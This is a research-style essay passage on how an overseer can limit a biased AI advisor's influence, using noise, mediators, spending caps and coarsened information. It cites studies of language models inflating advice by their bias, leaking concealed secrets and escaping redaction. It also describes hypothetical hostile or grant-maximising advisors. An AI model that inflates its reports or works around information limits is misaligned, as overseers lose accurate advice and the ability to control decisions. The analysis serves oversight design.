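The models typically inflated their advice by reporting the state plus their own bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The advice became somewhat less informative as the bias rose, but it did not turn into the few vague messages of the equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

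A decision-maker who knows the bias can subtract it. The researchers' simulated decision-maker did this by learning from each model's messages how reports related to states. At a bias of 0.12, the models' typical loss implies that hers was about 0.002. In theory, her loss at that bias would be 0.0352 with cheap talk, almost the same with the best noise or mediator, 0.0121 with the best ceiling and 0.0052 with four equal bands. None of these four methods would help her against models that behave like this, because her loss is already lower without them.

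If she took the reports at face value, though, she would choose almost exactly the actions that the models' bias favors, and she would lose up to 0.0144. The benchmark also ends before the models receive any feedback on how readers respond. A model that learned that its readers subtract the bias would have an incentive to inflate its reports further, like the agency in the budget example.

Some of the models could describe the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20% to 64%. The other four almost never did. The models may have recalled the intervals rather than calculated them, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. When the researchers gave a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash still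 named a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%.

Using the intervals would not have helped the models, because a vague message gives the expert a larger loss than a precise one when the decision-maker has already learned to interpret the reports. The hint raised the models' losses in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what the models would do when vagueness would help the expert.

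The researchers also caught an error that had reversed one of their main findings. Their program read the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as a report of 7.0. GPT-5.5 had described all seven intervals correctly, but the program recorded it as using only two. They found the mistake by scoring the text of the messages directly.

### An experiment with all four methods

None of these studies gave a language model a noisy channel, a mediator, a capped rule or coarser information. One experiment could compare all four. The standard model suits such an experiment because the decision-maker can choose any action. With only two actions, several of the methods often give the same result, as Whitmeyer showed for filtered messages and binding rules.

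The biases in *Truthful AI Advisors* are too small for this purpose. Even if models played the equilibrium perfectly, the best noise would lower the loss by less than 0.002 at every one of them. Biases of 0.2 and 0.3 would separate the methods much better. At 0.2, the five versions of the experiment would be:

- **Direct advice:** the model sees the state and sends a number to the decision-maker.
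- **Coarsening:** the model learns only whether the state is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8.
- **Noisy channel:** software replaces one message in sixteen with a random number.
- **Mediator:** the model reports to a program that recommends 0.2 or 0.6, using the budget office's odds.
- **Capped rule:** a program carries out the model's request, up to a limit of 0.8.

The next table gives the decision-maker's loss if the parties play the best equilibrium. The last column gives the loss if the model instead reveals everything it knows and the decision-maker can interpret what it reveals.

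| Version | Equilibrium, bias 0.2 | Equilibrium, bias 0.3 | Full revelation, bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 0.0608 | 0.0833 | 0 |
| Coarsening | 0.0193 | 0.0833 | 0.0193 |
| Noisy channel | 0.0533 | 0.0700 | 0.0101 |
| Mediator | 0.0533 | 0.0700 | 0.0533 |
| Capped rule | 0.0293 | 0.0540 | 0.0293 |

If the models act strategically, every method should beat direct advice at 0.2, and coarsening alone should stop helping at 0.3. If they keep revealing the state, every method should do harm.

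The decision-maker in this experiment has to adjust to the model's messages. A program could do this by re-estimating the average state behind each kind of message after each block of rounds and changing its responses. The model would see its earlier messages and the actions that followed. A second group of models could face a decision-maker that always takes reports at face value. Comparing the two groups would show whether models inflate their reports more once the decision-maker starts to discount them.

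The researchers should also explain each method to the model and check that it understands, because many people seemed to ignore the mediator in Hong Kong. For the noisy channel, they could explain the front-loaded code to half of the models and see whether the others find a useful code on their own.

The experiment would need more data for each condition than the benchmark had. At a bias of 0.2, noise should lower the loss by 0.0075. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,200 states per condition, and the benchmark had 200. At a bias of 0.1, the difference is only 0.0008, so the experiment would need tens of thousands of states per condition.

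## Which method an overseer of an AI advisor could enforce

Suppose the agency in the budget example has an AI advisor make its case to the treasury. The advisor reads the local records, works out how much the programme needs, and is biased towards a grant $10 million larger than that. The treasury, now the overseer of an AI system, can still choose any of the four methods, but it would have to do something different for each.

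| Method | What the overseer must control | What she must promise | How to check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Everything the advisor reads, including search tools | Nothing about her response | Compare the advisor's best guesses with the true figures later | The advisor exploits the extra detail |
| Noisy channel | The only route from the advisor to her | Not to read the original or ask again | Send test messages and count the errors | Cheap talk returns |
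| Mediator | The garbling procedure and access to its input | Not to read the report or change the odds | Publish the procedure and audit its draws | Cheap talk returns |
| Binding rule | The system that carries out decisions | Not to adjust individual requests | Compare requests with payments | The advisor inflates its requests |

### Withholding knowledge

A developer can leave a subject out of an AI system's training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and passages from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest models scored about as well as guessing. The filtering made them slightly worse at biology and no worse at more distant subjects.

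Filtering like this would ruin a medical advisor. One filtered model answered a question about dry lips by suggesting cancer. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that filtering removes knowledge of a whole field. Coarsening needs an advisor that understands the field but knows only roughly the answer to the case at hand.

Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. This took less than 1% of the training computation, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But when they gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did well on questions about those threats. They suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge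 in a database that the model consults only for trusted users. An overseer could similarly let her advisor look up the band a figure falls in, but not the figure itself.

Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget a subject, is a less reliable way to limit an advisor's knowledge than filtering. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, retraining took 13 times as much medical text to undo the most thorough filtering as to undo unlearning.

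The overseer therefore has to control the case file. Telling the advisor to ignore part of the file is unlikely to be enough. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a story of about 450 words. The word never appeared, but a second model asked to match a given word to one of two stories was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A story written with the secret word "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models avoided it so strongly that the avoidance revealed it.

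Removing facts from ordinary documents is difficult too. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) had models rewrite 514 emails and essays to remove whatever a given security policy protected. They counted a fact as removed only if a reader could no longer infer it. The most thorough method removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Masking individual words removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts but kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. An advisor working from redacted records would know either too much or too little. A short form that states the need only to the nearest $20 million avoids the problem if the advisor has no search tool to find the rest.

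A few leaks would do limited damage. At a bias of 0.1, the treasury loses 0.0033 if the advisor knows only the band and 0.0113 if it secretly knows the exact need. If the advisor could work out the exact need in one case in five, and the treasury kept trusting the bands, the loss would be 0.0049. Using bands would still lose less than the best ceiling, which loses 0.0087, until the advisor could do this in two-thirds of cases.

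Finding a source for the band is harder. An AI advisor often knows more than its overseer because it has read and analysed more, but the overseer could open the same files. Nobody knows the band until some system has worked it out, and if that is another system, she can ask it directly. Bands therefore suit cases where an outside body holds the fact and may show it to the advisor but not to her. For example, a hospital might let a program read patient records that an insurer may not see. In other cases she can only limit which documents the advisor reads, and imprecise knowledge of the wrong kind brings no gain, as the earlier example of an expert with three trials showed.

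### Adding noise to the answer

At a bias of 0.3, the best channel loses or scrambles 7 messages in 52, or about 13.5%. Now suppose the advisor's answer makes the same point three times and each copy faces that risk independently. The point fails to arrive only if all three copies fail, which has probability

(7/52)³ = 0.0024, or about 0.24%.

The noise that made the advice credible is almost gone. With the two-message code from the earlier example, the treasury's loss rises from 0.0700 to 0.0816, only slightly less than the 0.0833 it would lose with no advice. Two copies are enough to raise the loss to 0.0761.

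Once the advisor learns that the need is large, it has a reason to repeat its message. If the programme needs $90 million, the treasury grants $56.7 million when "high" arrives and only $30 million when it does not, so the advisor wants to make sure the message arrives. Before learning the need, it would have agreed to send each message only once, because repetition hurts both sides on average.

In principle, the treasury could compensate by making the channel noisier. If the answer contained three copies, an error rate of 51% per copy would bring the overall rate back to 13.5%. With ten copies, the rate per copy would have to be 82%. But the treasury would need to know how many copies the answer contained, and text that badly damaged would be useless for anything else.

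A long free-text answer can repeat the same message many times. The advisor may state a figure, justify it, compare it with last year's budget and describe the need as urgent, all of which point the same way. In Holtzman and West, models instructed to conceal secrets still revealed them through the setting and imagery of their stories. An advisor trying to get its point across could presumably convey much more.

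Short answers hid the secret better in that experiment. Jokes of about 12 words revealed nothing, though partly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Structure may matter as much as length. Five-paragraph essays of about 380 words revealed the secret for only one of the five models tested, while jokes as long as the stories revealed it for most of them.

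The best practical version is a one-field form that the software either delivers or loses as a whole, so repeating the message inside the form achieves nothing. The advisor submits a form only when it wants the larger grant and otherwise stays silent. This relies on the finding by Blume and colleagues that lost messages work as well as scrambled ones.

The treasury must also accept only one form per decision. This promise is harder to keep with an AI advisor than with a person, because the treasury can ask a fresh copy of the program in seconds, while asking an agency again takes another meeting. Three fresh copies with the same goal and the same file would in effect send the message three times.

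The treasury may also own the computer that holds the advisor's original answer. At a bias of 0.3, when the treasury receives no form, there is a 47% chance that the advisor sent one. Reading the original would cut the treasury's average loss from 0.0700 to 0.0544. All of that gain comes from the quarter of cases where no form arrives, so it is worth 0.0622 in each of them. If the advisor found out and conveyed nothing from then on, the treasury would lose an extra 0.0133 on every later decision.

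Alonso and Matouschek made this comparison for binding rules. By their reckoning, a treasury using noise resists the temptation only if it gives the next decision at least 82% of the weight of the present one, compared with 75% for a ceiling at the same bias. Noise therefore requires at least as much self-restraint as a binding rule and leads to worse decisions (0.0700 against 0.0540).

Software could delete the originals at once, but an overseer of an AI system usually wants a full record in case something goes wrong. As a compromise, another office could keep the record sealed until the treasury has paid. That office could also check the channel by sending test messages. It would need about 4,500 of them to confirm an error rate near 13.5% to within one percentage point.

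### A program or a second AI as mediator

The budget office's rule for a bias of 0.2 needs one yes-or-no answer and a random draw with odds of 1 in 16, and a few lines of code can handle both. The treasury and the agency can read the code beforehand, and the draw can come from a public source such as a lottery. The program will not correct an unlucky draw, as a human official might want to. An outside body would have to run the program and keep the answers sealed, because the treasury could read the advisor's answer if it ran the program itself.

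A second AI model's ability to read a long report and weigh its arguments would mostly be a handicap in a mediator. A model that wanted the best budget, like a budget office that shares the treasury's aims, would never make the random low recommendations that the method needs. A self-interested mediator might make them, but only if its bias ran opposite to the expert's, and two models that learned from similar text or came from one developer may well be biased in the same direction.

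A second model may also be bad at keeping the report secret. In Holtzman and West's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the secrets behind DeepSeek V3.2's stories 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. An overseer might therefore use a capable model to recover the report from a page of reasons attached to the recommendation. If she uses a second model, it should output a number and leave the random draw to ordinary software.

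The second model could be more useful as an inspector. Jeon and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether a reader could still infer a given fact from a text. It missed 1.5% of the facts that could be inferred and wrongly reported 2.6% of those that could not. It was far more reliable at this than any model was at removing the facts. An overseer could have such a model check each case file before her advisor sees it. She should test the inspector on files with known answers, because an inspector that resembles the advisor may overlook clues the advisor would use.

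*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses an AI go-between in a richer setting. Two regional managers must decide how far to expand or cut back, and each wants to make a similar decision to the other's. Each knows the local conditions and privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. An AI assistant knows the company's overall forecast. It tells both managers something about the forecast, collects a report from each and passes the reports on before they act. The analysis is mathematical and does not test real assistants.

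The forecast affects how honestly managers report their wishes. When it is strong, a manager with moderate wishes gains by exaggerating them, because the colleague will then move further in that direction. If coordination matters little, the company can gain by making the forecast less precise around the level where exaggeration starts to benefit managers. If coordination matters a lot, the company prefers to publish the whole forecast and hear only about local conditions. Managers who know each other's wishes accommodate them, which moves both away from what headquarters wants.

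Clever design adds little when both managers at least agree with headquarters on whether to expand. In one such case, publishing the full forecast cut the company's loss by 3.3% compared with managers who talked without it. Optimally blurring the forecast cut the loss by another 0.07%, and letting the assistant choose what to forward cut it by a further 0.02%. Most of the benefit came from the forecast, and a human go-between who knew it could have achieved the same.

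The last two steps were worth more, about 4.9% and 2.0%, in a case where managers could want opposite things and coordination mattered greatly. Even there, the 2.0% came from telling the managers more about the forecast after they had reported, and the assistant hid nothing they had said. The order matters because a manager who reports first has to consider the chances of good and bad news together. If bad news comes first, a manager who would prefer the opposite action may no longer report honestly.

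Sinchaisri and Wang also consider splitting delivery of the reports between two programs. Each program receives the forecast and one manager's report, determines what the other manager is told about that report, and is designed to serve the company's interest. Neither program can benefit the company by altering a report that the managers were willing to make, so forwarding reports unchanged is stable. The result does not extend to a single controller who can rewrite both reports, because changing both may benefit the company even when changing either one alone would not. Splitting control between programs could therefore replace part of the promise that a mediator would otherwise have to make.

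The managers may object, because the policy that is best for the company can leave them worse off than if they had talked to each other directly. If they can refuse the assistant, the company may have to blur the forecast further to win their agreement. The agency in the budget example might make a similar demand before it let its advisor report to a mediator.

### Binding the overseer to a rule

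A spending cap is the easiest of the four methods to build. The payment system carries out the advisor's requests up to $90 million and rejects anything larger, and the treasury sets the cap before it has heard any advice. A hospital could set up an infusion pump in the same way, so that it accepts the advisor's dose up to a fixed maximum. (The formula for the best cap assumes that too much is as bad as too little. Where an overdose is worse, the cap should be lower.)

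Automation makes the promise easier to keep in one respect. An official who approves each request has a chance to cut it by $10 million every time, but if the system pays automatically, the treasury has to step in to break its word. However, automation also makes it easy to cut every request at once. The treasury could compare the payment records with what the programmes turned out to need, work out the usual excess, and subtract it from every request with one line of code. The rule therefore needs a fixed term, with changes that apply only to later budgets and require the consent of someone outside the treasury.

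The overseer will still want some way to intervene in an emergency, and a great deal depends on what she can do with it. If she can trim requests, the two sides are back to cheap talk, with a loss of 0.0308. Suppose instead that she can only pay a request in full or refuse it, which leaves the programme with nothing. Refusing $40 million to a programme that needs $30 million is a much bigger mistake than paying it, so only small requests tempt her. In one equilibrium of this game:

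- if the programme needs less than $10 million, the advisor asks for $10 million;
- if it needs between $10 million and $20 million, the advisor asks for $30 million;
- if it needs more, the advisor asks for $10 million too much, up to the cap of $90 million.

An overseer with a stop button refuses any request between $10 million and $30 million and is willing to pay all the others. Her loss is 0.0093, only slightly higher than the 0.0087 under a cap that she cannot override. If she could also edit requests, she would lose nearly everything the rule gains. This could be an obstacle in medicine, because a clinician who must be free to change each dose cannot be bound by the advisor's request.

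The overseer can also limit the kinds of decisions the advisor makes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs an agent's accuracy, its alignment with the person it serves, and the range of problems it can handle. Delegating particular kinds of problems to a moderately misaligned agent can be rational if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the person cannot, but delegating everything is rational only with near-perfect alignment.

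The budget example shows the same pattern. Suppose the advisor has a bias of 0.1 on roads and 0.4 on hospitals, and the treasury sets no cap. If the treasury delegates both decisions, its average loss is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.0850, slightly worse than with no advice. If it delegates only roads, the average loss falls to 0.0467.

### Whether the theory fits an AI advisor

All these calculations assume that the amount the advisor wants is too high by a fixed sum, and that the overseer knows that sum. An AI advisor might have no bias, or a bias in an unexpected direction. The table shows what happens if the treasury assumes that its advisor wants $20 million too much, chooses the best version of each method for that case, and keeps responding to advice in the same way whatever the advisor's actual bias.

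| Method designed for a bias of 0.2 | Wants $20 million too much | No bias | Wants $20 million too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.0608 | 0.0408 | 0.0608 |
| Noise or mediator | 0.0533 | 0.0383 | 0.0533 |
| Cap of $80 million | 0.0293 | 0.0027 | 0.0347 |
| Three bands | 0.0193 | 0.0193 | 0.0193 |

The bands work equally well in all three cases, because averages far enough apart to deter exaggeration also deter understatement. The cap does little harm when the advisor is honest, since it matters only when the need exceeds $80 million. Noise and mediation waste much of what an honest advisor knows.

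A hostile advisor, one that wanted the worst possible budget, would ask for $80 million when the need was small and for nothing when it was large. Under the $80 million cap, the loss would be 0.46, more than five times the 0.0833 loss with no advice. An overseer who fears this has to limit how much any advice can change the budget. If the treasury let the advisor move the budget only between $45 million and $55 million, the loss would be 0.1108 with a hostile advisor and 0.0608 with an unbiased one.

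*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies the same trade-off when the overseer controls what the AI sees. The AI's aims are either the same as the overseer's or the opposite, and she does not know which. She must decide which patients to treat, knowing how many need treatment but not which ones. She gains 1 for each patient she treats who needs it and loses 1 for each who does not.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the overseer shows the AI an attribute that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI says so, and she gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI claims that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim matches the overall rate she knows, and she loses 0.6 per patient if she follows it.

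The overseer can reduce the stakes by revealing less to the AI. If 25% of patients need treatment and she shows the AI only an attribute that singles out 1% of them, the worst it can do is have that 1% treated needlessly. The good it can do is limited to the same share of patients. In the standard model, coarsening the advisor's information makes it honest, whereas here a hostile system still lies as much as it can, and its ignorance limits how many patients the lies affect.

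The theory also assumes that the advisor adapts its messages to the overseer's likely response. But the models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues mostly reported the truth plus their assigned bias. If training teaches an advisor to do this, garbling its reports only destroys information. Caps and bands depend less on the advisor's reasoning, because a cap limits what any request can achieve and an advisor that knows only the band cannot tailor its exaggeration to the exact need.

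Subtracting the average excess from such reports works less well if the bias varies. If the advisor adds nothing in half of cases and $20 million in the other half, subtracting $10 million leaves an error of $10 million every time. The loss is 0.01, the same as when the overseer delegates fully to an advisor with a constant bias of 0.1.

The habit may not survive further training, either. If a developer rewarded later versions of the advisor for the money they brought in, those versions might learn to seek as much as possible. Such an advisor would request the full amount every time under a $90 million cap, and the treasury's loss would be 0.2433, nearly three times the loss with no advice. The treasury could at least detect this, because almost every request would be at the cap instead of one in five.
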